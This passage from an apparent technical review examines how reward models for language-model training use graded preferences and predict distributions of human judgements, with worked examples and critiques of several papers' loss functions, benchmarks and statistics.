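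A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Gemma's cross-entropy against the assumed shares was 6.48 with no ties, a sign of extreme overconfidence, and 0.60 with 25% ties. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by at most one or two points, while RewardBench accuracy rose at some proportions and fell at others. When every pair was a tie, accuracy fell below 50%.

### When "slightly better" means different things

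People may use the same grade for preferences of different strength. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, but everyone cautiously calls their preference slight. The average label is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, and the best margin is 0.41 instead of 0.85. If everyone is equally cautious about every pair, all the margins shrink but their signs stay the same.

The problem is worse if cautious and emphatic people favour different responses. If 60% call A slightly better and 40% call B much better, the average label is 0.45 and the model scores B higher. This may be the right result if the minority cares more, but not if its members just express themselves more forcefully. The 75% instruction that Liu and colleagues propose would help only if annotators can judge what others think.

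*ResponseRank* avoids comparing grades between people. It compares each annotator's grades only with her other grades. Suppose she strongly prefers one response in a first pair and slightly prefers one in a second pair, and the model gives her choices leads of s1 and s2. The loss is

loss = −log[exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2) + 1)] − log[exp(s2) / (exp(s2) + 1)].

The second term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for the slight preference. The first term also favours a larger lead for the strong preference than for the slight one. If the strong preference has a lead of 2 and the slight one a lead of 1, the total loss is 0.72. With the leads reversed, it is 1.53. If an annotator calls every preference slight, her grades provide no ranking, and her answers count as ordinary votes.

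On MultiPref, using the stated grades this way raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points over a Bradley–Terry model, but the gain was not statistically significant over 30 runs. Ranking the pairs by how many of their four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points. *ResponseRank* attributes the weak result for stated grades to noise in people's reports and a shortage of pairs with different grades. The agreement signal also had the advantage of drawing on four people's judgements of each pair, so the experiment does not establish that agreement measures preference strength better than a grade does.

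### An ordered model with learned thresholds

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose required margins and target probabilities by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. They use ordered logistic regression, a standard statistical method for ordered answers. It can be understood as a model in which the annotator perceives the margin with some random error and thresholds divide the possible values into grades. If t_k is the upper threshold of grade k and m is the margin r(A) − r(B), then

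P(grade k) = σ(t_k − m) − σ(t_(k−1) − m),

loss = −log P(the grade the annotator chose).

The lowest grade has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one. The table shows the predicted answers for thresholds of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.

| Answer | Perceived margin | Share if m = 1 | Share if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | below −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 13.5% | 25.8% |
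| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | 24.5% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 35.4% | 25.8% |
| A much better | above 2 | 26.9% | 11.9% |

At a margin of 1, the loss is 1.04 if the annotator answers "A slightly better" and 3.05 if she answers "B much better". If everyone answers "A slightly better", the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.25, the middle of that grade's range. A slight preference therefore lowers large margins as well as raising small ones, whereas a required margin cannot lower large ones.

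Training fits the thresholds and the scores together. If the model can place every training pair in the range of its recorded grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. In their main version, the thresholds for A and B also mirror each other, as in the example, which makes sense if the order of the responses is random. The mirrored version did better than the unconstrained one in 10 of 12 tests.

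The choice of loss can change which response the model scores higher. Suppose 70% of people call A slightly better and 30% call B much better. The next table gives the margin for A that minimizes each loss, including the one in HelpSteer2, which multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight for each grade.

| Treatment of the grades | Best margin for A |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.85 |
| Required margins of 1 and 3 | 1.31 |
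| Loss multiplied by 1 and 3 | −0.25 |
| Target probabilities of 0.75 and 0 | 0.10 |
| Ordered model with the thresholds above | 0.31 |

The scales differ, so only the signs are directly comparable. Multiplying the loss reverses the majority's choice because the minority's 30% counts three times. With required margins, the strength of the minority's objection hardly affects the result. A's margin is 1.31, and it would have been 1.43 if the minority had called B only slightly better. The difference is small because raising c cannot increase the slope of the loss on any one answer beyond 1.

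### How the ordered model performed

Afsharrad and colleagues trained preference models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average score on RewardBench, in per cent.

| Training data and model | Required margins | Multiplied loss | Target probabilities | Ordered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
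| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

The ordered model beat the best alternative in three of these six settings, and in four of six on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. None of the alternatives was reliably strong, and the ordered model's average over all twelve results was about 2 to 4 points higher than each of theirs. The researchers used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

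These comparisons leave out an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In a separate analysis of Llama models trained on HelpSteer2, the ordered model made 282 errors on RewardBench and the Bradley–Terry model made 433. On those errors, the average margin in favour of the worse response was 0.50 for the ordered model and 3.83 for the Bradley–Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller margin as a sign of better calibration. But the penalty on the thresholds also limits the scale of the scores, and halving every score would halve these margins without correcting any error. Dividing each model's average margin on errors by its typical margin would give a fairer comparison.

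The ordered model learned something about preference strength. On 448 unseen HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact grade (out of seven) for 29.7% and came within one grade for 72.5%. The other models, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The ordered model predicted 60.2% of grades exactly on its own training pairs, so a large part of what it learned about strength did not carry over to new pairs.

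To imitate annotators who misjudge the scale, the researchers moved labels up or down one grade at random. When they shifted every label, the RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. This is weak evidence that the method can handle people who use the grades differently, because a one-grade shift never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. Random shifts in both directions also largely cancel out, whereas an annotator who exaggerates does so consistently.

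A developer who knows who gave each answer could learn separate thresholds for each annotator, so that the same margin could explain different answers from different people. At a margin of 1, someone whose highest threshold is 3 would answer "A much better" 12% of the time, and someone whose highest threshold is 1 would do so 50% of the time.

### Strength and disagreement

A strong preference is a large perceived difference between two responses, whereas disagreement is variation between people's preferences. A single margin cannot distinguish a crowd that unanimously has a slight preference from one that is evenly divided between two strong preferences.

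With the thresholds above, no margin fits a crowd split evenly between "A much better" and "B much better". By symmetry, the ordered model's best margin is 0, where it predicts only 12% for each of these answers. Moving the margin raises one probability but lowers the other. At a margin of 3, the model predicts 73% for "A much better" and less than 1% for "B much better".

The next table gives the best margins for five crowds, using the same target probabilities and thresholds as before.

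| Crowd | Target probabilities | Ordered model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: tie | 0 | 0 |
| Half: A slightly better; half: B slightly better | 0 | 0 |
| Half: A much better; half: B much better | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone: A slightly better | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 75%: A much better; 25%: B much better | 1.10 | 2.71 |

The ordered model, like cross-entropy on soft labels, cannot distinguish between the first three crowds. In the last crowd, a quarter of the people strongly reject the majority's choice, yet the ordered model gives this crowd a larger margin than the one that unanimously finds A slightly better. With that margin, it predicts that less than 1% of people will answer "B much better".

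Learning the thresholds does not solve this. All the pairs share the same thresholds, so moving them closer together would suit the divided crowds but not the crowd in which everyone sees a tie. A second output that sets the size of the random error for each pair could help. If the error were five times as large, the ordered model would predict 40% for each extreme at a margin of 0. Graded answers therefore contain information about disagreement, but a model with only one score per response loses it. Even with the second output, the grades for a pair, like plain votes, would not show which response divides people.

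Meta found that strength of preference and agreement between its annotators often go together, so each is a useful stand-in for the other on average. This fails when annotators strongly prefer opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues found that preference models score such pairs much like pairs on which annotators agree.

### Selecting pairs with large differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, use the size of the difference to choose training data. They start from the gap between the loss under the vote share and the loss under a single hard label. If a share p of people prefers A and the hard label is A, the gap for one pair is (1 − p) times the margin. For a 70/30 pair with a margin of 0.85, it is about 0.25. Their squared error is the average of the squared gap, which they write as

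squared error = [variance of p + (1 − mean of p)²] × average squared margin.

This quantity measures the effect of using hard labels. The researchers train their preference models with ordinary cross-entropy, not with this quantity. They conclude from the formula that the best training pairs have high vote shares that are similar to one another.

Splitting the error into two factors requires the squared gap between p and 1 to be uncorrelated with the squared margin, but the researchers estimate p from the margin itself. If p is the logistic function of the margin, the error is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at about 1.28, and then falls. The pairs with the smallest margins therefore do not have the largest error, so the theory only partly supports removing them.

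Lin and colleagues trained a preference model on Anthropic HH, ranked the training pairs by the absolute size of the model's margins, and trained a new model on those with the largest margins. They then used each preference model to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the language model's response to the one labelled as preferred in the dataset.

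| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |

The selected pairs gave clearly better results, but both subset columns show the result for the best of several subset sizes, so the results look better than they would with a size fixed in advance. Performance fell when the researchers kept too few pairs. They attribute this to the preference model learning an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

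It is less clear that the method selects pairs on which people agree. The researchers had GPT-4 judge each of 512 pairs twelve times. It gave the same answer every time for over half of the pairs in the top fifth by margin, and for less than 40% of those in the bottom fifth. This measures one judge's consistency, and a pair that strongly divides people could still have a large margin and pass the filter.

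Lin and colleagues also report "calibrated accuracy", which they calculate by converting the model's margins into probabilities. It rose as they removed pairs with small margins, while actual accuracy stayed about the same. This measure can rise simply because a model becomes more confident, so the increase does not show that the model's probabilities match the vote shares. Checking that directly would require many annotators. The researchers estimate that measuring a vote share between 30% and 70% to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 judgements per pair, depending on the share and the desired confidence.

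## Experiments with models that predict a distribution of judgements

A model that predicts a distribution of judgements for each response could preserve the disagreement that a single score loses. Researchers have tried four forms of output: a probability for each category, a mean and a variance, a set of quantiles, and random samples from a diffusion model.

A model that predicts a distribution of judgements can do well on two measures, ranking accuracy and fit. Ranking accuracy is how often the model gives the better response the higher score, which is usually the mean of the predicted distribution. Fit is how closely the predicted distribution matches the distribution of people's judgements. A model can rank well but fit badly. Suppose every annotator rates response A 4 out of 5, while half rate response B 1 and half rate it 5. A model that predicts a 4 for A and a 3 for B with certainty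 ranks them correctly by mean rating, but its prediction for B fits badly because nobody gave B a 3.

Most published results concern ranking. Zhang et al. and Wang et al. also test their models against disagreement between real annotators, and Wang et al. measure the distance between the predicted and observed distributions.

### Six categories and three losses

Li and colleagues compared cross-entropy directly with the optimal-transport loss. They lacked real crowd data, so they used a commercial language model to simulate a crowd's judgements. They took 12,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic HH, 8,000 about helpfulness and 4,000 about harmlessness, and produced a label distribution over their six categories for each of the 24,000 responses.

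For the response that the dataset marks as preferred, the language model estimated what percentage of a diverse group would choose each category. For the rejected response, the prompt included this first estimate and an instruction to expect a worse result. The language model then played seven characters, among them a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist, and chose one category as each of them. The researchers added every choice to the estimate as one more vote:

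new share = (old share × n + vote) / (n + 1).

Here n is the number of people counted so far, and the vote is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. The paper does not give the value of n for the first estimate. The seven characters supply 41% of the final label if that estimate counts as ten people, but only 7% if it counts as a hundred. Either way, the spread in the labels is a language model's prediction of human disagreement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are biased and suggest collecting real ones.

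They trained preference models with 1.3 billion parameters on these distributions, using cross-entropy, a "Wasserstein" loss or an "optimal transport" loss. For comparison, they trained a conventional Bradley–Terry model. Each preference model then supplied rewards for training larger language models with PPO. In the main test on prompts from outside the training datasets, evaluators compared five versions of Llama 2 7B, including one without reinforcement learning. The prompts came from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The table shows how often each version's response came first, in per cent.

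| Preference model used in training | Human raters | Average of seven AI characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Bradley–Terry | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Categories, cross-entropy | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Categories, "Wasserstein" | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Categories, "optimal transport" | 29.7 | 29.1 |

Random choice would give each version 20%. The optimal-transport version did best with the human raters and with every AI character, but Li and colleagues do not state how many people took part or how many choices they made. If the choices were independent, the 11.9-point lead over cross-entropy would need about 125 choices to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 0.8-point lead of cross-entropy over Bradley–Terry would need about 21,000. Six of the seven AI characters preferred the Bradley–Terry version to the cross-entropy one, so the test doesn't establish which of those two is better.

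It is also unclear how the "Wasserstein" version differs from the "optimal transport" version. In an appendix, Li and colleagues explain that optimal transport allows any cost for moving probability, whereas the Wasserstein distance uses a cost based on a distance, raised to some power. But the cost in their optimal-transport loss is already a distance, the absolute difference between two categories' rewards. With the same costs and a power of 1, the two losses would be identical. The Wasserstein version may use squared distances or different costs, but the paper doesn't give its power or cost matrix.

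Human raters chose the optimal-transport version 7.8 points more often than the Wasserstein version. If the two losses were nearly the same, much of that gap would have to come from chance differences between training runs or raters, and the lead over cross-entropy would be less convincing too. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs. They also give a single learning-rate schedule for the category models. Because the losses have gradients of different sizes, that schedule may have suited one loss better than another.

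Another of their tables gives the share of a crowd that would call each version's responses harmful. For Llama 2, the three harmful categories add up to 1.2% for the optimal-transport version, 2.4% for cross-entropy and 3.7% for Wasserstein. For two smaller language models, the optimal-transport and cross-entropy versions differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. These percentages are predictions by the researchers' own preference model, not human judgements. A language model trained using a preference model's scores will tend to score well on that model, or on a similar one, whether or not people like its responses. In a further test on 1,000 familiar kinds of prompt, the judges were AI characters like those that had helped to make the training labels.

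Li and colleagues plot the optimal-transport loss falling during training, but they do not measure how well the three models' predictions fit label distributions held back from training. PPO used only each model's mean reward, so the win rates depend on how well that mean guides training. The optimal-transport loss limits the error in the mean, which could explain an advantage even if the model trained with cross-entropy predicted the shares of severe verdicts just as well.

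### Nine ratings learned from comparisons

A category model can also learn from ordinary comparisons, without ratings of individual responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a language model to predict a rating from 1 to 9. The predicted distribution is the model's next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, rescaled to add up to 1, so the model needs no new output layer.

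The loss treats the ratings of the two responses as independent random draws:

P(A scores higher) = Σ_s P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s),

loss = −log P(the chosen response scores higher).

Suppose the model gives A an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives B a 7 or a 3 with equal probability. An 8 always beats B, and a 5 beats B half the time, so the chance that A scores higher is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.22.

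The researchers argue that such a model can represent disagreement between annotators because its distribution can have several peaks. It can, but the loss doesn't determine which item's ratings should have several peaks. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the model could predict that everyone rates A 5, while 70% rate B 1 and 30% rate it 9. It could also predict that everyone rates B 5, while 70% rate A 9 and 30% rate it 1. Both predictions give A a 70% chance of scoring higher, and both reach the lowest possible loss of 0.611, but people disagree only about B in the first and only about A in the second. Gaussian models trained on comparisons have the same ambiguity.

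The loss can favour a wide distribution even where people agree. Suppose everyone would rate two responses 5 and the model predicts exactly that. The predictions then give neither response any chance of scoring higher, so the loss is infinite whichever one the annotator picks. Spreading both predictions evenly over all nine ratings lowers it to 0.81. A predicted distribution may therefore be wide because two responses are hard to tell apart, even if nobody thinks either of them is terrible.

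The method works well for ranking. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 samples from two public datasets, Skywork Reward Preference and UltraFeedback. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o used as a judge. In a more controlled comparison, replacing the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same Qwen model lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1%. Much of the benefit depends on using the whole distribution. Scoring responses by the most probable rating instead of the mean lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses then tied.

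A second version adds labels for absolute quality. It steers the predictions for good responses towards 7 to 9, for normal ones towards 4 to 6 and for bad ones towards 1 to 3. In a test on role-playing conversations, with training on a mixture of role-play and general data, the methods had these average scores over four measures of ranking and selection:

| Method | Quality labels used | Average score |
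|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No | 66.3% |
| Bradley–Terry with a larger weight for larger quality gaps | Yes | 67.9% |
| Nine ratings | No | 68.1% |
| Nine ratings steered by quality | Yes | 70.2% |

Both the form of the output and the additional labels seem to help. The quality labels also improved calibration. On RewardBench, the researchers grouped the nine ratings into bad, normal and good and measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 26.7% for the original Qwen model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% after adding quality labels. But this test assigns each response one correct level, checked by GPT-4o and humans, so a model could score perfectly even if it couldn't predict how a crowd's ratings of one response differ. None of the main experiments compares the predictions with repeated human ratings.

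### A mean and a variance

Zhang and colleagues trained on real disagreement. Their mean-variance model predicts a normal distribution for each response, with mean r and standard deviation s. As in Thurstone's full law, the difference between an annotator's two values is normal, with mean r_A − r_B and standard deviation

d = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the two judgements. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A, with mirrored ranges for B. Because these boundaries are fixed, they give the predicted differences a unit of measurement, which simple votes do not.

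If two responses have the same mean, the predicted answers depend only on d:

| Answer | d = 0.5 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 30.9% |
| B slightly better | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Tie | 68.3% | 13.2% |
| A slightly better | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 30.9% |

The mean-variance model can learn the difference between the two columns from the annotators' answers. Its training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotators' label distribution and the predicted one, and the same prediction minimises both this loss and cross-entropy. So on graded comparisons, cross-entropy can favour a correct description of a polarised crowd if the model's output can represent it.

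The correlation ρ is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues reason that annotators judge similar responses similarly, so they set ρ to the share of ties times a multiplier between 0 and 1, which they tune on separate data. If half the annotators report a tie and the multiplier is 0.8, ρ is 0.4. Two equally divisive responses then need variances 1.67 times as large as they would with independent judgements to produce the same d. Part of the predicted spread therefore comes from the researchers' choice of ρ.

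They compared this model with an earlier mean-variance model by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which assumes independence and learns only from which response was preferred. They also trained a five-category classifier on HelpSteer2's individual ratings, again with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. All the models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, accuracy measures how often a model agrees with individual annotators' choices. Detection is again the AUROC for finding pairs with significant preferences on both sides, where guessing would score 0.5.

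| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Regression on mean ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Earlier mean-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-category classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

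The new mean-variance model detected divided pairs better than the Bradley–Terry models without losing accuracy. It scored a pair as more divisive when the difference in means was small and the standard deviations were large, with a weight on the standard deviations that the researchers had tuned on 500 other examples. However, it differs from the earlier mean-variance model in its loss, its use of ties and preference strength, and its correlation, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. Its detection score of 0.615 is also modest, since it means the model would give an agreed pair a higher divisiveness score than a strongly divided one in nearly four cases out of ten.

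The classifier had the best detection score on HelpSteer2. It learned from ratings of single responses, which show directly when some people rated a response 1 and others 5. Its lead over the mean-variance model is uncertain because the test data for each dataset contained only about 70 strongly divided pairs, which gives each score a typical sampling error of about 0.04. Even so, in this experiment a model trained with a strictly proper loss that ignores the distance between categories learned something about human disagreement.

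Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive a response is by the classifier's joint probability for ratings of 1 and 5. Presumably this means the product of the two probabilities, because their sum would also be high for a response that everyone rates 5. For each prompt in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, they averaged this measure over responses from five language models. Of the 50 prompts with the highest averages, 21 had produced both compliant responses and refusals, and 8 were underspecified. They do not report how common such prompts were in the rest of the benchmark, so the result is suggestive but does not measure how well the predicted distributions fit.

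The other prominent model of this kind predicts a distribution for each of several qualities. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, call the model URM. A standard loss for training a normal distribution on a rating y is

loss = log s + (y − r)² / (2s²).

When errors are large, a larger s lowers the loss, but the first term penalises unnecessary spread. Over many ratings, the loss is lowest when r is their mean and s² is their variance. Lou and colleagues use the predicted spread to represent variation in human preferences, and the differences within an ensemble of URMs to represent uncertainty in the model itself. They report strong results on RewardBench and find that scores with low uncertainty are much more reliable. This shows that uncertainty predicts ranking errors, but it doesn't show that the model predicts how people's judgements divide.

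### Quantiles

A small group of very low ratings may not be apparent from the mean and variance. A model can instead predict quantiles, such as the rating below which 10% of judgements fall. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applies this idea to preference models that predict several qualities of a response, producing a model called QRM.

Let τ be the chosen level, such as 0.1, q the predicted quantile and y an annotator's rating. The quantile loss is

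τ(y − q) if the rating is above the prediction, and

(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

At a level of 0.1, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction one point too high and 0.1 for one that is one point too low. The model therefore predicts a low value unless low ratings are rare.

Suppose 80% of people rate a response 4 out of 5 and 20% rate it 1. For a prediction between 1 and 4, the average loss at the 10% level is

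0.8 × 0.1(4 − q) + 0.2 × 0.9(q − 1) = 0.14 + 0.1q,

which is lowest at q = 1. At the 50% level, the average is 1.5 − 0.3q, which is lowest at q = 4. The median conceals the dissatisfied fifth, while the 10% quantile reveals it. In general, raising q lowers the loss as long as the share of ratings below q is smaller than τ.

Training on the 50% level alone has the same weakness as using the transport loss on single labels, since both favour the median. Averaging the quantile loss over every level from 0 to 1 avoids this, because twice that average is the continuous ranked probability score, which is a proper loss. But a real model predicts a limited number of quantiles, so it can miss a group smaller than its lowest level. Wang and colleagues also object that such models have unstable tails and that their quantiles can cross, for example when the predicted 20% quantile is lower than the 10%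 one.

The meaning of the quantiles depends on whether the training data contains individual or averaged ratings. The first release of HelpSteer2, for example, included only the mean rating for each response. In the example above, the mean of three annotators' ratings would be 4 in 51% of groups, 3 in 38%, 2 in 10% and 1 in less than 1%. The 10% quantile of these means is 2, although a fifth of the people gave the response a 1. With many annotators per response, the quantiles of the means would all move towards 3.4 and no longer show the disagreement. A mean-variance model has the same problem. If it is trained on averaged ratings, its predicted variance reflects how hard the average is to predict, plus the remaining sampling noise.

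### Samples from a diffusion model

Wang and colleagues object that all these models fix the form of the distribution in advance. A normal distribution, for instance, has only one peak. They instead use a diffusion model, best known for generating images, which learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Each sample from their model is a score, or a list of scores for different qualities.

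A fixed language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network, with about 12 million parameters, then learns as follows:

1. Take a real rating r0 from the training data.
2. Draw a random number e from a standard normal distribution and mix it with the rating: noisy rating = √a × r0 + √(1 − a) × e. A value of a near 1 leaves the rating almost intact, and a value near 0 leaves almost pure noise.
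3. Give the network the noisy rating, the noise level and the numbers that represent the text, and have it estimate e.
4. Use the squared error of this estimate as the loss.

If the rating is 1, a is 0.64 and the noise e is 0.5, the noisy rating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network estimates the noise as 0.4, the loss is 0.01. The estimate implies an original rating of (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8 = 1.075.

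Training with squared error on ratings normally teaches a model only their mean. Here the model can learn the whole distribution, because its input includes a noisy copy of each rating and the noise level. Suppose half of the annotators rate a response +1 and half rate it −1. Ordinary regression would predict 0. Given a noisy rating of 0.8 at the same noise level, the diffusion network should estimate the original rating at 0.94, because it was almost certainly +1. For a noisy rating of −0.8, it should estimate −0.94. To generate a score, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Half of the starting points should lead towards +1 and half towards −1, matching the split among annotators.

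Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 samples with ratings on up to 19 qualities. The largest source, UltraFeedback, supplied about 240,000 of these samples, and its ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. The loss ignores any quality that a sample's source did not rate.

The second version learned from 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons contain no ratings, so the researchers assigned artificial ones, always 1 apart and centred on zero, and added a Bradley–Terry loss. If these ratings are +0.5 and −0.5, responses of a kind that wins half its comparisons get +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. The diffusion loss then favours predicting two peaks for such a response, even if everyone agrees that it is mediocre, because the peaks reflect how often similar responses win rather than how people rate this one.

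To score a response, the model normally draws 32 samples, taking ten steps for each, and averages them. It also amplifies the influence of the text by estimating the noise at each step with and without the text and multiplying the difference between the two estimates by 7. A factor of 1 would give the network's estimate with the text.

These settings suit ranking. With the factor at 1, meaning no exaggeration, the first version's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 65.6% to 57.6%, and with 100 steps instead of ten it fell to 49.4%. In principle, though, the model should follow the learned distribution most faithfully with no exaggeration and many small steps. Wang and colleagues do not show how the two settings affect the fit to human ratings, so the settings that rank best may not represent disagreement best. At the default settings, scoring a response takes about 1.6 times as long as with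 FsfairX, a single-score preference model.

### Benchmark averages and matched backbones

The first diffusion model averages 66.2% over six benchmark scores, compared with 66.1% for URM and 64.1% for an eight-billion-parameter QRM. The lead over URM is too small to mean much. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds, their model averaged 65.9%.

Its average also owes a great deal to one benchmark, RMB. The last column below gives the mean of the other five scores.

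| Model | Reported average | RMB | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, trained on ratings | 66.2 | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| Diffusion, trained on comparisons | 65.8 | 78.2 | 63.3 |
| URM | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| QRM, 8 billion parameters | 64.1 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| FsfairX | 64.3 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| ArmoRM | 62.3 | 64.6 | 61.9 |

The RMB column probably mixes two measures. Wang and colleagues describe it as accuracy on pairs, but their figures for five other models, including ArmoRM and GPT-4o, are identical to those that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives for RMB with best-of-n evaluation, on which models score lower. The first diffusion model scores 63.8% on the best-of-n part. With the two parts weighted equally, it would score 70.9% on RMB and 65.0% overall. That overall score would be about a point below URM's, if URM's figure also covers both parts.

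Wang and colleagues base their strongest claim on a comparison with ArmoRM, which predicts ratings of several qualities, and QRM. They state that both models share their model's training data and backbone (the underlying language model), so only the output layer differs. But the names show that their diffusion model uses the Llama 3 backbone of FsfairX, while the QRM in their table is a Llama 3.1 model. The 2.1-point gain over QRM therefore does not isolate the effect of the output layer.

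The diffusion model can also be compared with FsfairX, whose backbone it uses without changing it. With its original single-score output, FsfairX averages 64.3%, two points above ArmoRM. Replacing that output with the diffusion network adds 1.9 points, or 0.8 when RMB is excluded from the average, but the training data also changed. Wang and colleagues also chose the network's size and training settings based on its results on RewardBench 2, one of the benchmarks in the average.

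The mean scores then served as rewards for training a language model with PPO. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting model scored 74.8, compared with 73.6 after training with FsfairX and 71.5 with ArmoRM. This is a small gain from a single reported run with each preference model. Since the rewards were averages over all samples and qualities, the predicted spread did not directly contribute to the gain.

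### How closely the samples match human ratings

The most direct test of fit uses HelpSteer2's individual ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For each response, Wang and colleagues compared the distributions of the diffusion model's samples and the annotators' ratings. They used the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares of each rating. Lower is better for all three. One baseline, the global distribution, predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response.

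| Quality and prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, global distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness, global normal distribution | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Helpfulness, single value | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness, diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, global distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
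| Correctness, global normal distribution | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Correctness, single value | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model did best on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, the global distribution had a lower Jensen–Shannon divergence and a lower L1 distance than the diffusion model, even though it does not depend on the response. The results are probably mixed because the diffusion model predicts roughly how high the ratings will be but not how they divide between neighbouring values. The Wasserstein distance, unlike the other two measures, penalises errors between neighbouring values less than errors between distant ones.

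The baseline Jensen–Shannon value of 0.254 for the single-value prediction of helpfulness looks like a copying error, because it repeats the value in the line above and is too low to be mathematically compatible with an L1 distance of 1.407. This does not affect the comparison between the diffusion model and the global distribution.

When few annotators rate each response, all the distances stay above zero even if the predictions are perfect. For example, if half of all people would rate a response 2 and half would rate it 4, a perfect prediction would have average L1 and Wasserstein distances of 0.5 each from the ratings of three random annotators. With so few ratings, the Wasserstein distance can also favour predictions that are too narrow, for the same reason that training on the transport loss can remove a minority's ratings from the prediction.

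Wang and colleagues also checked whether the samples form separate groups when the annotators' ratings do. For helpfulness, they found separate groups in 37.6% of predictions when the ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% when the ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% when some ratings were low and others high. Separate groups are thus more common when annotators disagree more, but they are only a weak sign of disagreement. Ratings are at least two points apart for 43% of all responses and, by these figures, for about 53% of the responses whose predictions have separate groups.

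A stronger baseline would predict how good each response is and add the same typical spread to every prediction. Beating it would show that the diffusion model can predict which responses people disagree about, and not just which ones they like. Another natural comparison is the five-category classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's ratings take only five values, so five probabilities can describe any distribution of them exactly. Wang and colleagues' objection that categorical models are limited by the coarseness of their categories therefore doesn't apply to this dataset.

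## Experiments that use predicted spread to avoid risky responses

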